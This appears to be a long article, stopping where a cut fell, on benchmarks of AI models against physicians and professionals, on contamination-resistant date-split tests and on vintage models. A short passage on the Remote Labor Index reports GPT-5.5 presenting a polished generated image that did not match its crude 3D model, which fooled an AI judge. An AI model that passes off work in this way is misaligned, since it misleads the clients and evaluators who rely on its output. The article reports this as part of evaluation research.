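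Mercor, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, compares models' scores on a public set of image-based medical questions with their scores on its own extended version. GPT-5.6 fell from 79.5% to 64.7%, and Opus 5 from 79.8% to 64.1%. These drops of about 15 points do not show that either model fell back on a habitual answer, because the new questions may be harder and the public ones may have leaked into training.

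### Physicians and models on real cases

Models have done better than physicians in other studies. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons from 2024 to 2026, and the model scored higher in all of them. Most used written summaries or actors playing patients. The three closest to real patients are by McDuff and colleagues (2025), Brodeur and colleagues (2026) and Ferber and colleagues (2026).

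| Cases | Model | Physicians' score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*; correct diagnosis among ten suggestions | Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| 76 emergency patients at triage; exact or nearly exact diagnosis | o1 | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| 311 emergency records covering eight diagnoses | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 78.1% | 87.8% |

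At emergency triage, the model made 51 correct diagnoses and the physicians made 42. If the answers were independent, the standard error of that 12-point gap would be about 8 points, so chance alone could have produced it. The gap is stronger evidence than it would be alone because the other studies' results are in the same direction.

PaLM 2 was built before developers routinely used rewards to train models to reason at length, so the fine-tuned version's skill probably came mostly from imitation. It listed the correct diagnosis more often than the physicians did, although some of the published cases may have been in its training data. Reward training shaped o1 much more heavily.

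All three studies simplify the doctor's job. At triage, o1 read text written by clinicians, who had already examined the patient and decided what was worth recording. In the study by Ferber and colleagues, the patient's side of the conversation came from discharge summaries, which hospitals write after the diagnosis is known. But the model had to decide which examinations to request, and it requested 53.5% of the relevant ones, against 38.3% for the physicians. This counts against the idea that models always answer when they should be gathering information.

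### How the same model can trail and lead

o1 scored 18 points lower than the physicians on mARC-QA but 12 points higher on the emergency cases. These results are compatible because the two tests contain different mixtures of patients. Kim and colleagues chose cases in which the usual answer fails, which they say doctors are unlikely to meet in practice. Most emergency patients have conditions that doctors have described many times.

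A model can be clearly worse than physicians at unusual cases and still have the better average. Suppose that the physicians' 18-point lead applies to unusual cases, which make up a share s of all patients, and o1's 12-point lead applies to the rest. The physicians catch up only when 18s = 12(1 − s), which gives s = 40%. If one patient in fifty is an unusual case, o1 still leads by more than 11 points overall. The two scores measure different things, so the exact figures mean little.

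People and models also fail for different reasons. A doctor may not think of a disease last seen in medical school, while a model that has read millions of medical documents is more likely to recall it. That breadth helps in open-ended diagnosis, where the question includes no tempting wrong answer, so broad routine expertise could be enough to do very well on the emergency cases. mARC-QA removes this advantage by requiring only basic knowledge, and its questions include tempting wrong answers.

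Researchers have not yet run the experiment that would separate these explanations. It would change one decisive finding in each of a set of real records and give both versions to physicians and models. Kim and colleagues tested physicians without matched versions, Bedi and Chen and their colleagues used matched versions without physicians, and the studies of real cases did not alter the cases. It is therefore unknown how much physicians' own performance drops when the decisive finding changes.

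An average also doesn't show what happens in the cases that go wrong. The *Nature Medicine* comment describes SCT-Bench, which tests how well a solver judges the effect of new and possibly conflicting information on the likelihood of a diagnosis. A system with nearly perfect scores on knowledge questions may still do poorly on it. Another test, NOHARM, examined the advice of 31 models on 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model, and a model's scores on knowledge tests were only a moderate guide to how safe its advice was.

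## Tests on events and tasks later than the training data

Kim and colleagues published their medical questions, so a newer model could score well by recalling the answers. The simplest way to protect against this kind of contamination is a date split, in which the tester uses only events or tasks from after the model's training cut-off. The model cannot have memorised answers that did not exist when it was trained, and the tester does not have to search its training data, which most developers keep private.

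A test item later than the training data can still be routine. A model has read about hundreds of interest-rate decisions before it is asked to predict a central bank's next one, and a programming problem published tomorrow may need only a technique that thousands of old problems also need. Testing on later items therefore removes contamination but doesn't guarantee that conditions have changed. It also requires knowing the real cut-off of the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the date a developer reports can differ from the effective one.

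### Models that stop at a past year

Some researchers avoid waiting for new events by training a model only on text from before a chosen year and testing it on what people learned afterwards. They call this a vintage language model. Asking a modern model to write as if it lived in the past is easier, but *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that this gives convincing results.

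Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest vintage model they knew of, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. TypewriterLM, built by Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens with a 1913 cut-off, about 98% of them from digitised books in Harvard's library. Ranke-4B, from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. All these models were pretrained by imitation.

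Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Levine and colleagues used a program that removes documents containing short word sequences typical of later periods. Even so, talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its later training also introduced modern influence, because Claude models judged its answers and wrote one side of its practice conversations.

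Luo and colleagues were stricter, removing library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes. For fine-tuning, they accepted a response only if its words came from a historical passage or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Their model, TypewriterLM, still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both facts to serial publications. The catalogue can list later volumes under the year the series began, so they passed the date filter.

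They then asked several models about 1,744 historical events. A correct answer shows knowledge if the event came before the model's cut-off and suggests a leak if it came after. The table shows the share of events each model could explain.

| Model | Parameters | Cut-off | Before cut-off, with the right year | Before cut-off, year ignored | After cut-off, year ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
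| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low leak rates, about nine events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, partly reflect the models' poor memory, since a model that recalls little also recalls few of the facts that leaked into its training. Even a rare leak can spoil a test of discovery, because a model could appear to discover a later theory that it had read about in a single footnote.

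Vintage models also have worse text to learn from. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%. They also trained a twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on modern web text. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, and removing the questions that made no sense in 1930 only halved its lead.

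### Learning to program from 1930

Nobody in 1930 could write Python, a modern programming language. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few example Python functions and asked them to write new ones, counting an exercise as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, which had seen a lot of code, but the vintage models improved slowly as they got larger.

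All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copied the example with small random changes would also have a fair chance of producing the right program in 100 attempts.

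In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm reports fine-tuning talkie to imitate 100,000 recordings of bug-fixing work. The fine-tuned model solved 4.48% of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, or about 20 tasks per run. A web-trained model with the same fine-tuning solved 5.75%, or about 26 tasks. The 1930 model solved between 16 and 23 tasks depending on the run, so the gap is small.

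Almost a century of missing text, including all the code on the web, therefore made little difference to the final score. Nearly all the 1930 model's skill must have come from the recordings. But both scores are so low that the two models may differ more in how much they could learn than the scores indicate.

### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would count success as artificial general intelligence. The system would have to produce a new theory, which goes well beyond adjusting a familiar method.

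The closest attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a *Nature* feature, describes the project. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it effects that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, who cannot tell gravity from acceleration. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

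*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also names Machina Mirabilis as an attempt at Hassabis's test, but the conditions differed. A model with training data that stops at 1900 has more to discover because it lacks special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. But the lift thought experiment gave the model one of the central ideas of general relativity, so it didn't have to work that idea out itself.

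The model's failure is also weak evidence about imitation in general. Before fine-tuning, GPT-1900, which appears to be Hla's model, scored 23.9% on a set of harder multiple-choice questions from school science, about what guessing would give. A model that weak at school science was unlikely to reinvent physics. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900's fine-tuning used responses that a modern model wrote freely. If the version Hla questioned was fine-tuned the same way, even its remark about pulses could partly reflect the modern model's knowledge of later physics.

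Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the obstacle is more basic than size. He grants that generative AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering formal proof, but he says it lacks a mechanism for abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so few observations to work from.

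A model learns addition in pretraining because the rule makes millions of recorded sums easier to predict. In 1911, almost everything written about gravity agreed with Newton, apart from oddities such as a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. A better theory would hardly have lowered the loss on that text, so pretraining on it would do little to push a model toward one. This argument about pretraining doesn't rule out a model learning physics that way and then finding a better theory by working on the puzzle for a long time, helped by reward training.

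Plentiful data may not be enough either. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. The model came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system, so it had learned something about each one but not the rule they shared.

Hassabis's test has no useful human baseline, because nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests testing whether a system can find simple theories in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Testers could make these worlds easy enough for ordinary physicists to solve, so that a model's failure would be more informative.

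### New bugs in real projects

For commercial models, the most common date split uses programming tasks. SWE-bench has been public since late 2023, so any later model may have trained on its bugs and their solutions. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps collecting new tasks. It finds code changes that resolved a reported problem and came with tests, and a language model works out how to install the software. The program keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the human fix and all the failing tests pass after it. It collected 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, and 294 of those tasks form the benchmark.

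The benchmark compares each problem's date with each model's release date. Using the release date is cautious because developers stop collecting training data before then. Every model also runs in the same simple harness, because elaborate harnesses and repeated attempts had made published scores hard to compare.

Badertdinov and colleagues compared results on SWE-rebench with those on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that contamination might have inflated some models' scores on the older set. But the score differences could also arise because the newer tasks are harder or more often faulty. People checked SWE-bench Verified for vague descriptions and bad tests, while SWE-rebench uses a model for this. The model's labels for the clarity of a description matched human judgments in 79% of 413 cases, but always choosing the more common label would have matched in 80%. For whether the tests were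 sound, the model's labels matched in 67%, compared with 56% for the more common label. Some flawed tasks probably remain, and these lower every model's score, regardless of its training data.

Comparison with a second model that has an earlier cut-off can separate the two effects. In this invented example, model A's training data ended before either set of tasks existed, while model B's ended after the first set appeared but before the second.

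| | Older tasks | Newer tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, has seen neither | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| Model B, may have seen the older set | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Contamination cannot explain model A's drop, so those 6 points estimate how much harder the newer tasks are. The remaining 9 points of model B's drop estimate the effect of contamination. This estimate is rough, because the models start from different levels and the same tasks may not be hard for both. Testing many models on a steady stream of dated tasks is safer. A change in difficulty should affect all the models' scores in the same month, whereas contamination should make each model's score fall at its own training cut-off.

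LiveCodeBench already provides a stream of contest-style problems, added by release date. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) extends the idea to bugs in whole projects, and leading systems did poorly on them. Because those bugs were new, contamination can't have raised the systems' scores, but the low scores alone don't show how much it had raised their scores on older tests.

Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison using writing style. They had Claude rewrite 2,048 questions, which ask for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, in the prose of the 1800s. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, scored 66.2% on the questions in modern prose and 54.0% on the rewritten ones, while the score of TypewriterLM, a historical model, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. This suggests that some of Qwen's skill at everyday reasoning depended on familiar prose, since rewriting that simply made the questions harder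 should have lowered both models' scores.

Even new bugs that the model never saw in training mostly test broad routine expertise. A bug reported last week is usually in a project whose code and conventions the model learned in training, and it needs a kind of repair that programmers have made many times. The leading models have also had reward training, so their scores on tasks newer than their training data, or on tasks taken from professional work, are weak evidence about imitation alone.

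### Forecasting

Forecasting has the strictest date split, because nobody knows the answer when the contestants reply. Metaculus, a site where people and programs give probabilities for future events, runs contests of this kind. Its score for one forecaster against another is usually

score = 100 × ln(first forecaster's probability ÷ second forecaster's probability)

where both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. If professionals gave an event 70% and bots gave it 57%, the professionals lead by about 20 points when it happens.

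If the event does not happen, the professionals trail by about 36 points, because they gave that outcome a 30% chance and the bots gave it 43%. A contest therefore needs many questions to show which side forecasts better.

Bots that can search the web are not limited to what they learned in training. Suppose a model's training ended in January and the question is who will win an election in August. Without search, the model has to rely on what it knew in January, but if it can search, it can read yesterday's polls and its training cut-off hardly matters. The test then measures how well the whole system finds and weighs current evidence, which is closer to how a professional forecaster works. But a bot might also find a betting market on the same question and copy its price, which would earn it a good score with very little judgment.

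Researchers can test models on questions about past events to avoid waiting for the answers. But if the models can search the web, they may find the outcome in an article written after the event or an older page updated since. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a certain date, avoid this problem. A tester can ask a model whose training data ends in 1930 about 1931 and score the forecast immediately, as long as no later text has leaked into the data.

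A forecaster with only routine expertise can also earn a high average score. If a type of event happens one year in twenty, a forecaster who says 5% every year will do well over time without understanding what causes it. An adaptive forecaster would notice the year in which the usual frequency no longer applies. To test whether bots can do this, contest organizers would have to report separate scores for questions where the historical frequency was a bad guide. They would need to pick those questions before the outcomes were known, since otherwise they would be selecting the surprises. Giving the professionals and the bots the same articles would then show whether a gap between them came from judgment or from finding better evidence.

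## Benchmarks built from professionals' own work

Accountants, lawyers and designers leave a record of their skill in the files they give clients and employers. Researchers now pay for such files to test whether models can do the same jobs, and the files can also be used to train models. But a finished file shows what the professional produced in one case, and an adaptive expert also has to notice when the next case is different.

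### From finished work to training data

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished work to build a test. They work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, they hired 358 people to provide samples of past work that the freelancers were authorised to share. They bought 550 projects for $15 to $200 each, or $41 on average. The projects in the test had originally cost an average of $633, so buying a finished project is much cheaper than commissioning a new one.

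Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. A developer could train a model to copy the deliverable or reward the model's own attempts based on how well they compare with it. Mazeika and colleagues use their projects only for testing and keep 230 of the 240 private so that developers can't train on them.

Finished work is limited as training material because it seldom records which options the professional rejected or why. In the card game with changed values, models that had copied bare answers adapted far worse than models that had copied worked reasoning, and finished work is more like the bare answers. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* that the texts used to train models capture only part of the judgment that professionals develop over years.

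Outsiders can rarely tell how much professional work a leading model was trained on. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's performance on work tasks partly to targeted training for professional settings, but does not say in its announcement whose work this involved, or whether the model was trained to imitate that work or to earn rewards. Nearly all the models in the tests below were also trained extensively with rewards.

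### Seven-hour tasks in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own test, covers 44 occupations, from compliance officers to film editors, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that individually account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product. GPT-4o classified the tasks in a government database as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency.

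Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. In one example, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a potential client, using a price spreadsheet and World Health Organization standards that the model must look up. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them.

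Experts in the same occupation compared the model's deliverable with the professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each of the 220 published tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

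When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest score. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, o3 35.2% and GPT-4o 12.5%. Of these three, only GPT-4o answers without extended reasoning. The order is therefore consistent with reward training having helped, but the models also differ in many other ways.

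Work that lost a comparison could still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The experts judged about 29% of them unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they thought the model's version was better after all. If GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use.

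Scores rose quickly in 2026. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), Epoch AI's comparison of three work benchmarks, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro led in February with 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* later reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly less than GPT-5.5, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

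OpenAI's later launches did not feature this score. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) used GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the table for GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score. GDPval-AA uses the 220 published tasks, but judges compare one model's files with another's. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1600 points. These ratings show how models compare with each other, but not with professionals.

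### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) are larger than GDPval's tasks and more varied in form. They include 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, music and small web applications. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5. One project is to redesign an existing engagement ring with a stone of a different shape and deliver a 3D model with realistic images.

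Three evaluators judge each project. Each one reads the brief and opens both the model's files and the freelancer's. To pass, the model's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would have to accept it as the commissioned job. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When Mazeika and colleagues published the test in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. GPT-5 reached 1.7%. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, and some had more than one of these problems. One agent produced an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and collecting data from websites.

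The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but they would have agreed nearly as often by chance because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work becomes more complex.

Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In the latest ranking from Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, Claude Opus 5.5 is at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The top two are one project apart, at 51 and 50 out of 240.

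Part of the increase may come from better test conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. But Claude Opus 4.5 had also been given more time and software than the first agents, and it scored only about 4%. The models themselves have therefore probably improved a good deal.

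The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, and calibrated it on earlier models, for which people had accepted 3.3% of projects. The judge then accepted 17.9% of projects from GPT-5.5 and 18.8% from Claude Opus 4.8, two newer models, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its crude 3D model. A judge can discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. But like a routine skill, its pass mark was tuned to familiar cases, the older models, and stopped working when the new ones made more polished files.

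### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

The same model can look close to replacing professionals on GDPval and almost useless on the RLI. The table shows three OpenAI models tested on both. The comparison is inexact because GPT-5.2 used more reasoning on GDPval than on the RLI, and GDPval's launch paper is unclear about whether GPT-5's figure includes ties.

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Gap |
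|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% | 37 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% | 69 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% | 79 points |

The gap therefore widened until the spring of 2026. It has probably narrowed since, because GDPval scores can rise little further while the best automation rate has more than tripled. If the latest models would do at least as well on GDPval as GPT-5.5 did, the gap is still at least 64 points.

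RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but length explains little of the difference in model performance. Models won less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but in the RLI their success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models still cannot do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, yet they finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

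A stricter pass mark does not obviously explain the difference either. A GDPval deliverable can lose narrowly to a professional's and still be usable, and about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable. An RLI deliverable also has to match a professional's, but the evaluator mainly judges whether a client would accept it.

The kind of output seems to matter most. GDPval tasks mostly end in text, spreadsheets and slides, while RLI projects mostly end in visual or audio work. Even in GDPval, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and check them. Models have been trained on enormous numbers of reports, but probably on far fewer records of someone building a 3D model step by step. Relevant practice also seemed to matter more than general ability in chess.

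### How new the tasks are

GDPval aims to cover the typical work of each occupation, and experts rated its 220 published tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how representative they were. Typical tasks suit a test of economic value, but choosing them tends to exclude the unusual cases that would separate adaptive from routine experts.

The published tasks, which the launch scores and GDPval-AA are based on, have also been available since 2025, so later models may have trained on them. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model with access to accounts of what happened.

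The RLI is better protected, because most of its projects are private and none of the descriptions can be found by searching the web. Its projects are also real jobs for particular clients, with those clients' odd requirements. The ring comes close to Hatano and Inagaki's test of understanding, because a stone of a different shape needs a different setting. The new stone is a marquise, which has two pointed ends that jewellers often protect with V-shaped prongs. Fable 5 gave it rounded prongs, which the Center for AI Safety called low-effort, and the ring would not have been accepted as finished work.

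But the RLI also leaves out much of what makes work unpredictable. Freelancers sold samples of work they had completed, and reviewers removed projects that required talking to the client. Projects where the client changed their mind halfway, or where the freelancer discovered that the brief could not work, were therefore unlikely to be included.

In both tests the instructions are complete, so somebody has already decided what the problem is and which information matters. Suppose an accountant prepares the same monthly report for a client, and this month the client has sold one of its two businesses. The accountant has to notice that last month's comparison no longer makes sense. If the instructions include "exclude the business sold on the 12th", the accountant doesn't have to notice this. The calculation may still be difficult, but a routine expert can do it.

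Patwardhan and colleagues partly tested this by giving GPT-5 requests cut to 42% of their original length, without details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The result is suggestive, but no professional worked from the short requests, and even a good one might have guessed the wrong format without a chance to ask.

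This matters for what a high GDPval score would mean in an office. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed when a professional lets the model try once, checks the result and redoes the task if necessary:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

For GPT-5, this is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes without the model. The professional could notice that the usual method does not fit either while writing the request or during the almost two hours spent checking the result, so the estimate assumes that a person supplies most of the adaptation. Brand and Burnham similarly expect high scores to shift people's work towards planning, delegating and checking rather than replace whole jobs.

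### Adding the unusual case

Benchmarks built from professionals' work could test adaptation by adding changed versions of existing tasks. As with the chess and medical tests, each changed task needs a matching routine version, and the same group of professionals must do both.

The request for a medical equipment quote could come in an ordinary and an unusual version with identical wording. In the ordinary one, the client's attached email mentions a hospital with reliable electricity. In the unusual one, it mentions a clinic that has power for only four hours a day, so the usual refrigerator would not keep vaccines cold. The model would have to notice the problem in the email and offer a different product. A grader looking mainly at presentation might even prefer an equally polished quote for the wrong refrigerator.

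Brand and Burnham describe a task in which a lawyer decides whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. A tester could write two breaches with the same facts, one before and one after an amendment made after the model's training cut-off, and put both versions of the law in the folder given to the model. A model that relied on the law it had learned in training would get the first right and the second wrong. Testers would have to replace the pair as newer models came out, as with dated programming tasks.

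Companies have their own policies, some of which differ from what is usual in the industry, and the tasks in both benchmarks leave these out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) comes closer by testing models on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather the context themselves and are judged by the standards Epoch expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Finding out how much of the missing 35% came from the unfamiliar workplace would require setting the same tasks at a company with more usual habits. The fairest human comparison would be with a skilled person in their first week, since Epoch's staff already know its habits.

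HiL-Bench tests whether agents recognise that they lack information and ask a useful question. In Scale Labs' ranking, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7%, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3%. OpenAI says that Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the result. A test of this skill also needs to include complete requests, because an agent that always asks would never miss a gap but would ask many unnecessary questions.

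In law and finance, the 2026 benchmark that comes closest to these designs is Mercor's APEX-Agents. It has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each taking an expert about two hours. The model works in a deliberately messy folder. In a task about a data breach, the folder also contains files about another client and about privacy laws outside the European Union, so the model has to work out which rules apply. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February, 30%. But Mercor revised its tasks to make them harder for models, and measuring how much the mess affected the score would require running the same tasks in clean folders.

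Other 2026 benchmarks cover these professions without isolating the effect of a change. The best scores in Scale Labs' tests of professional reasoning are 59.5% in finance and 61.6% in law. Agents' Last Exam has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with an average score of 77.4% but a pass rate of only 45.9%. So the best agent does most of the required work but often misses something important. A single score cannot show whether it misses more in unusual cases.

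### Learning from earlier cases

In GDPval and the RLI, nothing carries over from one task to the next, so they cannot show whether a model learns from experience as Hatano and Inagaki's farmer does. Two experiments from 2026 let agents learn from case to case.

Wang and colleagues had 30 people each do 20 tasks with an agent built on the model Qwen3.6-35B. Half the people had writing tasks and half had visual ones, such as charts. In each session, the agent made a first draft, the person corrected it by editing the file or commenting, and they continued until the person was satisfied. The system also kept a list of the criteria that the corrections revealed, such as one person's preference for bold titles or another's for plain wording.

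For each kind of task, five people worked with an agent that did not learn. Another five had an agent that wrote notes and procedures for itself after each session, without changing its parameters. The other five had an agent whose parameters were adjusted after each session by preference tuning, to make the final version more likely than the first draft. Wang and colleagues measured how many of a task's final criteria the agent met in its unaided first draft, when any learning could have come only from earlier tasks.

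| How the agent learned | Improvement over the 20 tasks | Improvement on separate held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and procedures | 4.5–12.9% | 3.2–6.6% |
| Adjusted parameters | 4.5–20.9% | 4.8–5.2% |

The agents learned on the job within a few sessions. What they learned from one person helped on that person's later tasks, and some of it helped on other people's. On criteria that several people shared, the gains ranged from 0.3% to 8.8%. But each group had only five people, and the gains on held-out tasks were modest. The agents also mainly learned individual people's preferences, which are useful for an assistant to know, but good routine experts learn them too.

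In *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents store lessons from finished cases without changing the model's parameters. After each case, their system sorts the reusable lessons into four parts: facts about the field, warnings drawn from failures, procedures that worked, and an ordering of cases from easy to hard. When a new task arrives, the system puts the relevant lessons before the request. For example, if an agent failed because its output was in the wrong format, the next agent gets a reminder to check the format.

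Ma and colleagues compared this with four simpler methods, including giving the model a few worked examples, a checklist or a set of general rules. They used six kinds of task, all from the development of AI systems, such as diagnosing why a training run had gone wrong. The stored lessons matched or beat the best alternative on all six, with the largest gains on the more complex tasks. One agent could also use lessons that another had collected. However, each kind of task was represented by a single case, tested in three rounds with five wordings of the request. The fifteen results per task are therefore better evidence of sensitivity to wording than of how well the lessons would work on different cases.

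Stored lessons could also make an agent more rigid. Practice made people less flexible in the water jar experiments, and a note that a procedure has always worked puts the same habit in writing. An average over all later cases could hide this rigidity, as in the following example with invented numbers.

| | Ordinary later cases | Later cases where an old lesson is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without notes | 60% | 50% |
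| Agent with notes | 75% | 45% |

If one in ten later cases requires adaptation, the notes raise the average from 59% to 72% even though they make the agent worse on those cases.

Wang and colleagues' design could test for this with a small addition. One of the person's standing preferences could change at the fifteenth task, for a reason that appears only in the new task's files. For example, the files might show that a journal forbids bold titles. The tester would count how many more sessions the agent needs before its first drafts follow the new rule, and check whether it goes back to bold titles when the next task is for a different journal. Human assistants who had worked with the same person for fourteen tasks would provide the comparison.

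## New mathematical proofs in 2026

In the tests of professional work, a professional had already produced a good answer, and similar files may have been in the models' training data. An open problem in mathematics has no recorded solution, so a correct proof is strong evidence that a system has gone beyond its training data. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so there is little doubt they are correct, but it is harder to tell whether adaptive or routine expertise produced them.

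### The Riemann hypothesis, fluid flow and 722 manuscripts

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis implies that this estimate is never far off. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below 10^12, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes have a real part of exactly 1/2. The function's inputs are complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part).

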